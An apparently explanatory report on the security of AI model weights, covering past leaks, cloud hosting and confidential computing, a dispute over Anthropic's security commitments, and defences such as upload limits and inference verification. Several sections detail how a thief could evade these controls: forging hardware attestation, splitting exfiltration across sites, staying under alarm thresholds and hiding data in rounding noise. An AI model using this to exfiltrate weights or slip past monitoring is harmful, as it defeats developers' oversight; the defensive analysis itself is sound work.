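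A model from the French company Mistral leaked in a similar way in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded it as "Miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's commercial models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 and distributed quite openly.

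The leaked version of Miqu was compressed to about five bits per weight, so its 70 billion weights take up about 44 gigabytes, compared with 140 at full size. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company recognise its own model or trace a copy to a particular customer. A watermark may discourage people who could lose a job or a contract from leaking a model, but it can't undo a leak. Mistral reacted mildly and suggested that the uploader give it credit.

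In both the Meta and Mistral leaks, as far as anyone knows, the leaker had permission to hold a complete copy of the weights or got one from someone who did. The leakers count among the people who can read weight files, though they worked outside the developer. Neither company's own employees were involved, so an assessment based on staff access would have missed both leaks.

NovelAI, a smaller company that sells AI-generated stories and images, lost weights to an outside attacker. It announced in October 2022 that somebody had broken into its code repositories. The files that then spread online included the weights of its image generator, although the company's notice mentioned only software and source code. The model was far from the frontier, and its weights took up a few gigabytes, but the theft shows that people who break in to steal code will also take weights if they find them nearby.

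### Cases where the weights stayed put

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than two thousand pages of documents about the company's AI chips and the software that runs them in large clusters, according to the Justice Department. The indictment alleges that from May 2022 to May 2023, Ding copied material from Google's files into the Notes application on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

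Google discovered the main set of uploads around the end of 2023, about 19 months after they began. Investigators looked into Ding's history after a further upload from China and after learning that Ding had presented a Chinese start-up to investors in Beijing. They also found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in December 2023, making it look as if Ding was at work in the United States.

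The method would not have worked for weights. Even at 100 kilobytes a page, two thousand pages come to 200 megabytes, one ten-thousandth of a 2-terabyte model. But the case is still useful evidence about insiders, because Ding deceived one of the world's most technically capable companies for more than a year using ordinary access, office software and a colleague's help with the badge.

Other known cases also involve knowledge about models. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of staff discussions about its technology, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 but not the public. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he took confidential information about its Grok models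 shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI. This allegation is weaker evidence than Ding's conviction.

In 2026 contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic got unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, one of the most capable models in the world, but took no weights or customer data. They exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a string of characters that lets a program send queries to a model. According to The Next Web, the access lasted several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April and shut it off within 90 minutes.

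Fortune (2026) reported the same month, citing Bloomberg, that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had been able to use Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them was a third-party contractor. This may be the same incident, since the month, the model and the contractor all match, but it could be a separate one.

Someone who steals an API key can use the model only while the key works, and the developer can cancel it. Anthropic could also review the records of what the contractors asked, which it could not do with someone running stolen weights. thezvi considers biological misuse unlikely in this case and would worry most about distillation, the one way temporary access could turn into something permanent.

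Keys leak fairly often. In 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had put a key on the public code site GitHub. For about two months, anyone who found it could have queried at least 60 of the company's models, some apparently customised for SpaceX and Tesla. Such a leak is strong evidence of how carefully a company handles passwords, but very weak evidence of how well it guards its weight files, which may have separate protections.

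### How much the record can show

The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and the contractors' use of Mythos Preview does not change that. The finding depends on what counts as theft. Meta and Mistral shared their weights willingly, and the recipients broke the terms. NovelAI's loss looks much more like theft, but it involved a minor model, and the company did not explicitly say that the files included weights. If all three count, weights have leaked several times, but nobody has publicly confirmed that a thief took a frontier model from its developer's systems.

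A record of zero known thefts is limited evidence that theft is rare. Take five frontier developers over three years, or 15 developer-years, and assume that every theft becomes public. If each developer suffered an average of 0.2 thefts a year, the expected total would be three, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5 per cent (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Rates much above 0.2 would be unlikely to produce a record of zero, while a rate of 0.1 would be fairly consistent with it. If only one theft in ten becomes public, the same calculation rules out only rates above two thefts per developer per year.

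Probably only a small share of thefts by careful thieves becomes public, judging by how the known cases came to light. The people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu published the files. Google caught Ding after a further upload and a public appearance in Beijing. Anthropic heard about the contractors from an outsider, and a security firm that scans GitHub found xAI's key. None of these cases first became public because a company noticed someone copying its weights.

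Because of how they come to light, the known cases over-represent people who wanted attention, people who were careless and people whom prosecutors could reach, so they can't show which kind of access is the most dangerous. They do show that outsiders who legitimately hold a copy sometimes leak it, employees sometimes steal for a foreign business, and contractors can end up with far more access than anyone intended.

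Each of the two language models leaked after its developer gave complete copies of the weights to people outside the company, so the number of developers explains little about how these leaks happened. Most closed developers don't give complete copies to ordinary customers, but many place them with the cloud companies that run their models.

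## Copies held in another company's data centres

A cloud company that runs a developer's model keeps complete copies of the weights on its own machines, just as the customers who leaked LLaMA and Miqu did. Unlike those customers, its staff don't need to be able to open the files, so the company can try to set up its machines to run the model without letting any employee read the weights. The developer then has to decide how far to trust that setup.

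### Who controls the machines

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes two ways a developer can use a cloud company. It can rent machines and storage and build its own service on them, or the cloud company can offer the model through its own AI service, such as Amazon's Bedrock. Anthropic uses both arrangements.

| | Developer's own data centre | Rented machines | Cloud company's AI service |
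|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns and repairs the machines? | Developer | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Who runs the software that divides each machine among users? | Developer | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Who runs the program that loads the weights? | Developer | Developer | Cloud company |
| Who holds the decryption key? | Developer | Either | Either, and rarely public |
| What can the developer see? | Everything | Its own software and logs | Mostly what the cloud company reports |

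On rented machines, the developer can see who logged in to its software, which programs ran and how much data they sent, but not who opened a server or plugged something into it. Jain and colleagues point out that the host also owns the wiring and switches between the chips, and that a developer can't audit the people who work on them. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, says in its *Security Model* documentation that the infrastructure provider can read anything in the machines' memory unless they use confidential computing.

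### How AWS isolates the models on Bedrock

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has published more than most hosts about how it separates itself from the models it runs. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, each developer's models run in a dedicated deployment account that the developer cannot enter. *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*, a thread on AWS's question forum, quotes older documentation on the preceding step, in which each developer uploaded its models to an escrow account. Bedrock could call the models from there, but the escrow account had no permissions to access Bedrock.

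AWS blocks model developers from accessing the systems that run their models in its data centres, to reassure customers that Anthropic or any other developer won't see their prompts. This also prevents developers from checking their own weights there.

All Bedrock models run on the same serving software, Mantle, according to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* says the company has removed every technical means for its operators to access customer data. The parts of Mantle that handle weights also produce signed measurements of the software they are running. The underlying machines use Nitro, AWS's own security hardware and software. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* says no AWS employee or system has any mechanism for logging in to a Nitro host or reading the memory of its virtual machines. AWS's *Operator access*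 says the company logs all administrative operations centrally.

If these descriptions are accurate, a bribed AWS engineer can't simply log in to a replica and copy it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that such claims are hard for outsiders to verify, but AWS had the security firm NCC Group review its claims about Nitro in 2023. That review is evidence about Nitro, though it came more than two years before AWS described Mantle.

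Most of these promises concern customers' data, and AWS says much less about the weights. The limits on reading memory should protect both, since prompts and weights pass through the same machines. The documentation does not specify who at AWS can change a deployment account or approve a new version of Mantle. Separate accounts also give little protection against a serious flaw in Mantle, which could expose every developer's models on Bedrock at once.

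The documentation mainly covers what individual employees can reach. AWS itself designs the Nitro hardware, writes its software and decides which versions to install, so the company could presumably change what its employees can reach. Google is in the same position with Confidential Space, and Microsoft with Azure Confidential VMs.

### The dispute of November 2025

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised this possibility in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), which he posted the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out the kinds of attacker its safeguards are supposed to stop.

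Habryka mainly argued that an AI company's weights are no more secure than its compute providers. In the policy, Anthropic had committed to be highly protected against several kinds of attacker, including corporate espionage teams, and did not explicitly exempt teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Claude was available in many of those companies' regions, so Habryka inferred that the model's weights were in ordinary data centres there, without the extra precautions of a government cloud.

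He then imagined a senior executive at one of the hosts ordering a theft. The host's team could alter the access logs, or redirect a newly started copy of the model to a different machine. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras or tamper-proof records in these data centres. He argued that a competent team with unlimited physical access could therefore extract the weights without too much difficulty, and that Anthropic was probably violating its policy as a result.

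The policy did exclude about ten non-state groups that had state-level resources and could develop new attacks from unknown software flaws. Habryka didn't think the hosts fitted this exception, because they wouldn't need a new attack to get into their own buildings. If Amazon and Google counted, he also doubted that only about ten organisations would be equally capable.

Habryka did not consider Anthropic's choice of hosts especially reckless, and said he wasn't sure whether good security at Anthropic was good for the world. He wanted the policy's wording and Anthropic's practice to match. In a postscript, he guessed that Microsoft's data centres were substantially less secure than Amazon's or Google's, and so open to a wider range of attackers, but he gave no evidence for this and said he was not confident.

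Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections without exception everywhere it deployed its models, including in clouds. He would not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the hosts could extract the weights even with an executive's backing. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the concern was addressed by the May 2025 policy change, which excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 covers. The two answers are compatible, because Anthropic could apply ASL-3 everywhere even if it doesn't cover the hosts' executives.

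Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, said directly that Habryka's scenario was out of scope. He also doubted that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. At this level of capability, he worried about individual terrorists and small groups, and he thought security against most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain that threat.

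#### Who counts as an insider

Karnofsky's answer depended on treating people at the hosting companies as insiders. Anthropic's policy defines a sophisticated insider by access to systems that process weights, but it did not specify whose employees were included. Habryka and the people he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's staff, or at most its contractors. Karnofsky cited a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency that seemed to support a broader meaning. A participant who searched RAND's 2024 report found that it nearly always used the word for employees, though one phrase suggested a wider group.

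Habryka estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people would count as sophisticated insiders under Karnofsky's reading. Habryka and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that most people who met the definition worked at Anthropic, and that he didn't think thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to weights.

Habryka objected that the definition refers to access to *systems*, without specifying that the access must be authorised. A data centre manager has no permission to read the weights but may be able to walk up to a machine that holds them. Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to weights, and that he had asked around but still wasn't sure why the definition was worded that way.

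Either reading created a difficulty for Anthropic. If access to the systems is enough, the exclusion covers many people at the hosts, and Anthropic is promising much less than readers thought. If only people with authorised access count, most of the hosts' staff fall outside the exclusion, and Anthropic has to be able to stop them. Karnofsky guessed that people without authorised access would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but said he was not personally confident of that.

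#### What each side established

Habryka showed that the policy was unclear about some of the organisations closest to the weights. He suggested making an explicit exception for major compute providers, replacing the word "insider", or at least defining it. Karnofsky agreed to push for the policy to be clarified or revised in the next version. Nobody had a reliable count of the people involved, and Habryka's two estimates differ by a factor of at least 20.

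Habryka did not show that taking the weights would be easy. Another participant cited AWS's description of Nitro and argued that reaching a server is very different from reading what is on it. Habryka replied that attackers with physical access have a long record of defeating such protections, and that Anthropic had itself published a paper on what data centres would need to do to resist such attacks. Both points are reasonable, but neither establishes what protected Claude's weights in November 2025, and Clinton's statement didn't describe those protections either.

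Karnofsky had the stronger argument about motive. Habryka himself gave only about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year. On X, he described how it might become worthwhile for Microsoft. He supposed that 30 per cent of its share price depended on having the best model, and that stealing weights made that 10 percentage points more likely. The expected gain would be 3 per cent of the company's value (0.3 × 0.1). With a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, the theft would break even if exposure cost the company 30 per cent of its value (0.03 ÷ 0.1).

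The entrepreneur Max Hodak answered that this would be a felony and that executives would go to prison. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, whose managers cheated on emissions tests despite similar risks. But Habryka's calculation covers only the shareholders' money, and the executives who gave the order would risk prison themselves. All three companies had also invested in Anthropic or agreed to, so they would be damaging their own investment. Google, however, has competing models, which give it a motive that a company that only rents out data centres would lack.

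Anthropic's promise listed attackers by type, not by how much they wanted the weights, so it could cover a theft even if that theft was unlikely. The more worrying case is probably a foreign intelligence agency that recruits a few of a host's technicians, because it has a stronger motive and doesn't need an executive's approval. Anthropic says its ASL-3 safeguards don't cover insiders working for a state, whichever company employs them.

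### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is meant to let a developer run a model on another company's hardware without having to trust that company. The chips still have to work on unencrypted weights because, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, methods for computing on encrypted data are too immature for models of this size. Confidential computing therefore aims to decrypt the weights only inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of the hardware whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read.

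In their reference design, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with one key and encrypts that key with a second one. The second key stays in a key management service, which uses keys on request but should never reveal them. The encrypted file can then go into ordinary cloud storage.
2. The developer and the host agree on a loader, the program that will decrypt and run the model. It contains no secrets, so both can inspect it.
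3. The host starts the loader inside the protected area. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the loader and of the software beneath it, and any change to either produces a different fingerprint.
4. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a document that contains the fingerprints and the public key. This proof of identity is called an *attestation*.
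5. The key management service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those the developer has approved.
6. If they match, the service unlocks the key to the weights, encrypts it with the loader's temporary public key and sends it back. Only that loader can open it.
7. The loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips, over an encrypted connection if the chips support one.

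If an administrator at the host adds code to the loader to send the weights elsewhere, the loader's fingerprint changes and the check in step 5 fails. Nobody at the host can then open the weights file.

The check is only as reliable as the approved fingerprint. If the host compiles the loader, the developer can't be sure that the compiled program matches the code it inspected. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which each side compiles the same code separately and confirms that the results are identical. The developer also has to withdraw approval from old loaders. Otherwise an attacker can start a version with a known flaw, let it obtain the key and then use the flaw to get the weights.

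Where the key management service runs matters even more. Using the host's own service is easiest, but the host then controls both the encrypted file and the keys to decrypt it. A thief who takes over the developer's administrator account there can also change who may decrypt the file, without attacking the protected hardware. A developer can avoid this by running the service on its own machines elsewhere, but it then has to build and defend the service and reach it over an outside network.

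The third option is to run the key service inside the protected hardware, so the key never leaves it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. But it is hard to build, because some protected hardware has no permanent storage for a key.

A claim that a model "runs with confidential computing" means little unless the reader knows who controls the encryption key. If the host's own key service manages the key, confidential computing may stop an ordinary technician from stealing the weights, but the developer still has to trust the host.

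### Where the protection fails

The whole procedure depends on the hardware's signature, and in 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed how to forge it. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they physically attached equipment to a server and monitored the encrypted traffic between its processor and its memory. Patterns in that traffic let them recover a key that an Intel processor uses to prove its identity. With it, they could produce valid proofs for software that had no protection.

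The equipment cost less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000. The attack worked on recent Intel server processors with fully up-to-date security status. The researchers also extracted secret keys from a protected virtual machine on recent AMD processors.

The weakness affects current AI chips indirectly. Nvidia's chips produce their own proof of identity, but a complete system also relies on proof from the processor beside them. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's proof, which let them present an Nvidia proof from a different computer as their own. They ran AI software without protection, and it still passed the checks. In the scheme above, a developer's key service could send the key to such a machine. Chuang and colleagues did not report tests on AWS's Nitro or on the AI chips that Amazon and Google design, so their result doesn't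 show whether those have a similar weakness.

According to the researchers, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Intel (2025) says its protections are still not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD says the same of its own protections in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no fix.

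The researchers describe two partial defences. Users can check that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accept proofs only from processors known to be in one. This works well against a stranger with a server at home, but doesn't help if the thief works in the secure data centre, which was Habryka's scenario. Both chipmakers assume that whoever runs the building can be trusted, but a developer that adopts confidential computing to avoid trusting the host does not make that assumption.

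Confidential computing has other gaps that an attacker can exploit without attacking the processor. The weights are still unencrypted in chip memory. Jain and colleagues say that the largest protected group of Nvidia chips fills one rack, and that the confidential computing system doesn't encrypt traffic between racks. If a model runs across several machines and one of them lacks the feature, the protection fails for all of them. The protection also covers only the running model, so an attacker could still steal the weights from an unencrypted backup stored elsewhere.

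Confidential computing is still worth having, because remote hackers and administrators can't attach equipment to a server. It narrows the set of potential thieves from everyone who can log in to a machine to the much smaller group who can physically open one, plus anyone who finds a flaw in the protected software.

*AI Security Priorities* reports that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working to bring confidential computing to the machines that serve customers. A forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, gives about a 70 per cent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. Customers mainly want these services for privacy, but the protected area that holds their prompts can also hold the weights. Businesses that pay for private prompts may therefore end up paying for much of the weight security too.

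### Two proposals from 2026

CloakLM, software from Jain and colleagues, is designed for cases where a thief has already copied the contents of a chip's memory. A model's layers are normally stored in order and in long unbroken stretches, so a thief can reassemble them fairly easily. CloakLM loads the layers in a random order, scatters each one across memory in 2-megabyte pieces, and can scatter them again while the model runs. It also fills the connection between processor and chip with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying through it.

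The researchers tested CloakLM on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. In about eight hours, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory copy without CloakLM, but nothing larger than 64 megabytes with it. Copying 48 gigabytes out through the congested connection took more than eight minutes instead of 45 seconds. Infrequent scattering had no measurable effect on the speed of answers, though loading took longer.

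These results are promising for a defence that needs only about 300 lines of code, but the attack tested was fairly crude. It tried different orders for the pieces until one gave the right output. Every piece of the model is still in the copy, unencrypted, and a better attacker might find clues to which pieces belong together. Jain and colleagues say they are trying to make theft harder and can't make it impossible.

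CloakLM also assumes that the operating system and hypervisor (the software that divides a machine among users) are trustworthy, because anyone who controls them could read the record of where each piece went. It could hinder a technician with a probe or another customer on the same network, but a cloud company that runs the hypervisor could get around it.

*AI Security Priorities* instead proposes new hardware, a *secure weight module* that would store the weights and do all the calculations inside one sealed device. Banks and certificate authorities already keep encryption keys in sealed devices that use a key without revealing it, and the module would do the same for a whole model. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions, so a thief could not load a program to copy the weights out. The weights would be stored in memory that can be written only once, with no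 route to the area that handles questions and answers. If someone tried to open the device, it would erase itself.

Such a module would address the physical attacks that chipmakers now exclude, and the host would supply little more than electricity and cooling. But nobody has built one. It would have to contain a powerful AI chip, which makes it more complex than the devices that protect keys. Firms working on tamper resistance against leading states estimate that this technology needs another 18 months to four years of development, and the complete module is probably several years from production. Developers would also need a way to repair the module's software that a thief could not use.

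Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation, because the model's answers still have to leave it. The agenda treats this as an unsolved problem. Some of its authors work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which co-wrote the paper on confidential inference and sells security assessments to AI companies. They disclose this, and their caution about how far off the module is makes the proposal more credible. But this overlap means that much of the public thinking on the subject comes from a small group of people.

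### When an encrypted copy adds risk

If a developer stores one more encrypted copy of its weights in another company's data centre in a different country, the added risk of theft depends mostly on whether the decryption key is ever sent there.

| Arrangement at the new site | Who could make the copy usable |
|---|---|
| Storage only, with the key kept elsewhere | Someone who also steals the key or breaks the encryption |
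| Storage only, with the key in the host's key service | The host, or a thief who takes over the account |
| The model runs there on ordinary machines | Anyone who gains full control of a machine, and possibly someone with physical access |
| The model runs there with confidential computing, and the developer controls the key | Someone who can attack the hardware physically, or who finds a flaw in the protected software |

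The first arrangement adds very little risk. A thief could keep the file in the hope of decrypting it later, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic list as a risk. But a frontier model loses much of its value to most thieves within a year or two, so a file that takes ten years to open would be worth little to them. The risk is greater if the thief also recorded the messages that carried the key to a running replica, because those messages use a different kind of encryption, which future quantum computers are much more likely to break.

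A storage-only copy is more dangerous if it shares a key with other copies. If the developer uses one key for the files in all 30 regions, a thief who obtains it from any site can open a file taken from the site with the weakest storage security. If each region has its own key, the thief needs both the key and the file for the same region. For this reason, Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies with one key.

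Running a model in another company's data centre adds a group of people who can reach the hardware. If the site is abroad, a government may also be able to order the host to let its agents in. Those agents would get nothing they could use from machines that only stored the encrypted weights, but machines running the model hold the weights unencrypted in chip memory. Whether the agents could read them would depend on the hardware's protections, which its makers don't promise will stop someone with physical access.

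## How limits on outgoing data affect theft from many sites

A thief who can read the weights on a running machine still has to get them out of the building. Doing this over a network means sending terabytes past a boundary that the developer or its host can monitor. At one megabit per second, far slower than most home broadband, a thief could send the documents that Linwei Ding took from Google in roughly half an hour, but would need about 185 days to send a 2-terabyte model.

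Model weights are so large that a developer can protect them by capping the rate at which any data leaves, which would do little to protect emails or source code. This cap is usually called an *egress limit*, and Anthropic lists one among its security controls. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes that way, however they broke in.

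A cap on outgoing data works even against an unknown software flaw, provided the thief can't change the cap. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), by Ryan Greenblatt, proposes putting several independent meters on the same cable and using cables that physically cannot carry more than a set amount of data. Such simple equipment is much easier to check than the software on an AI server.

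### How low a limit can go

A training cluster has no customers, and its staff only need to send out logs, test results and a little traffic for remote control, so the developer can set a very low limit on outgoing data until the run ends. Greenblatt suggests training in a separate data centre with stricter limits than the one that serves users, then physically moving the finished weights to the serving site.

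A limit on outgoing data must leave public-facing servers enough capacity to send their normal answers. Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, estimates that OpenAI sends out about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A limit just above that traffic would therefore let the whole model out in about a day. The estimate is rough because it scales up another company's traffic by a guessed amount. A commenter on the post suggested 1 to 10 terabytes for both the daily text from each data centre and the size of the model, and Rinberg largely agreed. With those ranges, sending out the whole model would take between a few hours and ten days.

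A thief could not use the whole outgoing data allowance unnoticed, because customers would stop getting answers. The thief can more safely use the spare capacity that the developer keeps for busy periods. The developer can reduce this spare capacity by allowing short bursts of traffic while capping the daily total.

The limit a service needs also depends on the type of content it sends. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. One image adds 12 million bits, half an hour of speech adds 230 million, and half an hour of video adds 9 billion. A service that offered all four would need a limit nearly 40,000 times higher than one that sent only text. The researchers suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from those that produce video, so that the language model's limit can stay low.

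Developers can also compress the outgoing text. If both sides of the boundary hold the same small, less sensitive model, the receiving side can use it to predict much of each answer, and the sender only has to supply the rest. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues compressed chat text to about 9 per cent of its original size this way, which would stretch a one-day theft to roughly ten days. They also tried letting a strong model answer only ten yes-or-no questions from a weaker one outside the boundary. This corrected between 7 and 72 per cent of the weaker model's mistakes, depending on the test, so it isn't reliable enough to use yet. They suggest giving the most capable models the strictest limits, but this would not help much if every model above a certain size were extremely dangerous.

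Another option, which Karvonen (2024) proposes in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, is to hold back outgoing text to which a language model assigns low probability. Even if the filter let a gigabyte a day through unchecked, stealing 2 terabytes would take 2,000 days. This estimate assumes the thief can't make stolen data look like ordinary text.

Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, gave about a 25 per cent chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to attack the building itself, and about a 60 per cent chance that they would be a useful line of defence. How well the limits work depends largely on the ratio of outgoing traffic to model size, which only the developers know accurately.

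### Time and the chance of success

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* includes a simple model of how long a theft takes. The thief, already inside a server, sends the weights out in answers to accounts under the thief's control:

T = Mc ÷ (ENs)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the study |
|---|---|---|
| T | Days needed to get the whole model out | Calculated |
| M | Size of the weights in bits | 28.8 trillion (3.6 terabytes) |
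| c | Fraction of that size left after compression | 1/32 |
| E | Bits sent to each user per day | 240,000 for text alone |
| N | Accounts working for the thief each day | Up to 200,000 |
| s | Share of those bits that can carry stolen data | Up to 0.1 |
| p | Chance of detection per day | 0.001 |

Compression reduces the time, so c is a fraction (1/16 for sixteenfold compression). The thief succeeds only by escaping detection on all T days, which has probability (1 − p)^T.

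At the highest values of N and s, the thief extracts 600 megabytes a day through text. Stealing the uncompressed model takes 6,000 days, and the thief has about a 0.2 per cent chance of success. Compressing the model to 1/32 of its size (c = 1/32) cuts the time to 188 days and raises the chance to 83 per cent. If users also receive one image a day, stealing the compressed model takes less than four days.

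These results depend heavily on p, the assumed daily chance of detection. If p were 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the 188-day theft would succeed only 15 per cent of the time. The calculation also keeps p constant however much the thief sends, but 200,000 accounts are probably easier to notice than 200, and compressing a huge model on someone else's servers uses computing power that monitoring software might detect. The formula is most useful for comparing defences, since halving E or N doubles the time a theft takes.

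### How small a stolen model can be

The researchers tested compression on two small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained each compressed model further, as a thief might, and then gave it MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
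| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight. The study describes this as sixteenfold compression, though 16 ÷ 1.15 is nearer 14. The larger model lost 22 points at elevenfold compression. It had a twentieth as much further training, which may explain the difference, but the experiments don't separate the effect of training from that of model size.

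The study's figure of up to a hundredfold has less support. The researchers could rebuild the weights of Llama-3-70B, a larger model from Meta, with little error from 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold reduction. But they did not have the resources to evaluate the rebuilt model fully, so how well it would answer questions is unknown.

A frontier model may have a trillion weights or more, over a hundred times as many as Qwen2-7B. Within one family of small models, the researchers found that the larger ones compressed with less error, so a frontier model might shrink further than these did. But a multiple-choice exam may miss damage that would show up in a long programming task. A thief who finds a version already compressed by the developer to 4 bits per weight can't expect another sixteenfold reduction. For a 16-bit file, sixteenfold compression seems a sensible figure for a defender to plan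 around. Hundredfold compression may be possible, but nobody has demonstrated it on a working frontier model.

### One site or ten

Suppose a thief can send one megabit per second out of each data centre without exceeding its limit on outgoing data. A 2-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits, so stealing it from one site takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. Sixteenfold compression reduces that to about 12 days. A thief who has broken into ten sites can take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in 18.5 days without compression.

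Suppose also that the chance of detection is 2 per cent a day. It makes a large difference whether this is the chance for the whole company or for each site separately.

| Theft | Days | Chance of success if the company has a 2% daily chance of noticing | Chance of success if each site has its own 2% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, full-size weights | 185 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Ten sites, full-size weights | 18.5 | 69% | 2.4% |
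| One site, sixteenfold compression | 11.6 | 79% | 79% |
| Ten sites, sixteenfold compression | 1.2 | 98% | 79% |

If the company's overall chance of noticing the theft stays at 2 per cent a day, using ten sites instead of one cuts the theft from 185 days to 18.5 and raises the thief's chance of success from 2.4 to 69 per cent. If each site independently has a 2 per cent chance of detecting the leak each day, the thief gains nothing by splitting the theft. With k sites, the theft takes T/k days, where T is the number of days needed at one site, but the thief has to avoid detection at k sites each day. The chance of success is therefore still (1 − p)^T, where p is each site's daily chance of detection.

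A new site therefore makes this kind of theft easier if it adds outgoing capacity without adding a new chance of detection. A developer could avoid adding capacity by capping the total outgoing rate across all sites. If ten sites shared one megabit per second, the theft would take 185 days no matter how many of them the thief used. In practice, the total probably grows somewhat with each new site, because each site needs spare capacity for busy periods and for taking over when another site fails.

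The same problem can arise inside one building. The earlier estimate for Project Rainier was at most 7,800 replicas. If each could send one megabit per second and nothing capped the total, a thief could copy out the whole model in 34 minutes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can intervene. Extra replicas under the same administrators usually give a thief few new ways in, but they can greatly speed up the theft unless a shared limit caps their combined traffic.

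Separate alarms also have to be independent in practice. If all ten sites run the same monitoring software, a thief who has found a way around it at one site can probably do the same at the other nine, so ten alarms are not much more likely to detect the theft than one.

A thief can also send less from each site. Suppose every alarm ignores leaks below half a megabit per second. Ten sites sending 0.4 megabits per second each would deliver the uncompressed model in 46 days without setting off any alarms. Software that added up suspicious traffic from all the sites could catch this, but its designers would have to choose which traffic to add up. Rinberg and Karvonen's team say there is no single right way to choose, since the thief might use one customer's account, a little of everyone's traffic, or all the answers from one chip.

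### Checking whether the model wrote the answers

An egress limit treats all outgoing data alike. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose checking whether the model would have produced the outgoing answers. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but a starting number called a seed determines the random choices, so someone with the same model, question and seed can reproduce nearly the same answer.

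Their system works in four steps:

1. A server at the boundary records every question and answer, along with the seed and the version of the model.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of these records at random and runs the same model on them.
3. For each token in the answer, it calculates how likely the model was to choose that token with that seed.
4. The security team investigates if a user, machine or site produces too many unlikely tokens.

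Answers don't always match exactly even when no one has tampered with them, because chips can round numbers slightly differently when they handle different numbers of requests at once. In the experiments, about 2 per cent of tokens could have come out differently for this reason. A thief who wants to avoid detection can use only this small variation.

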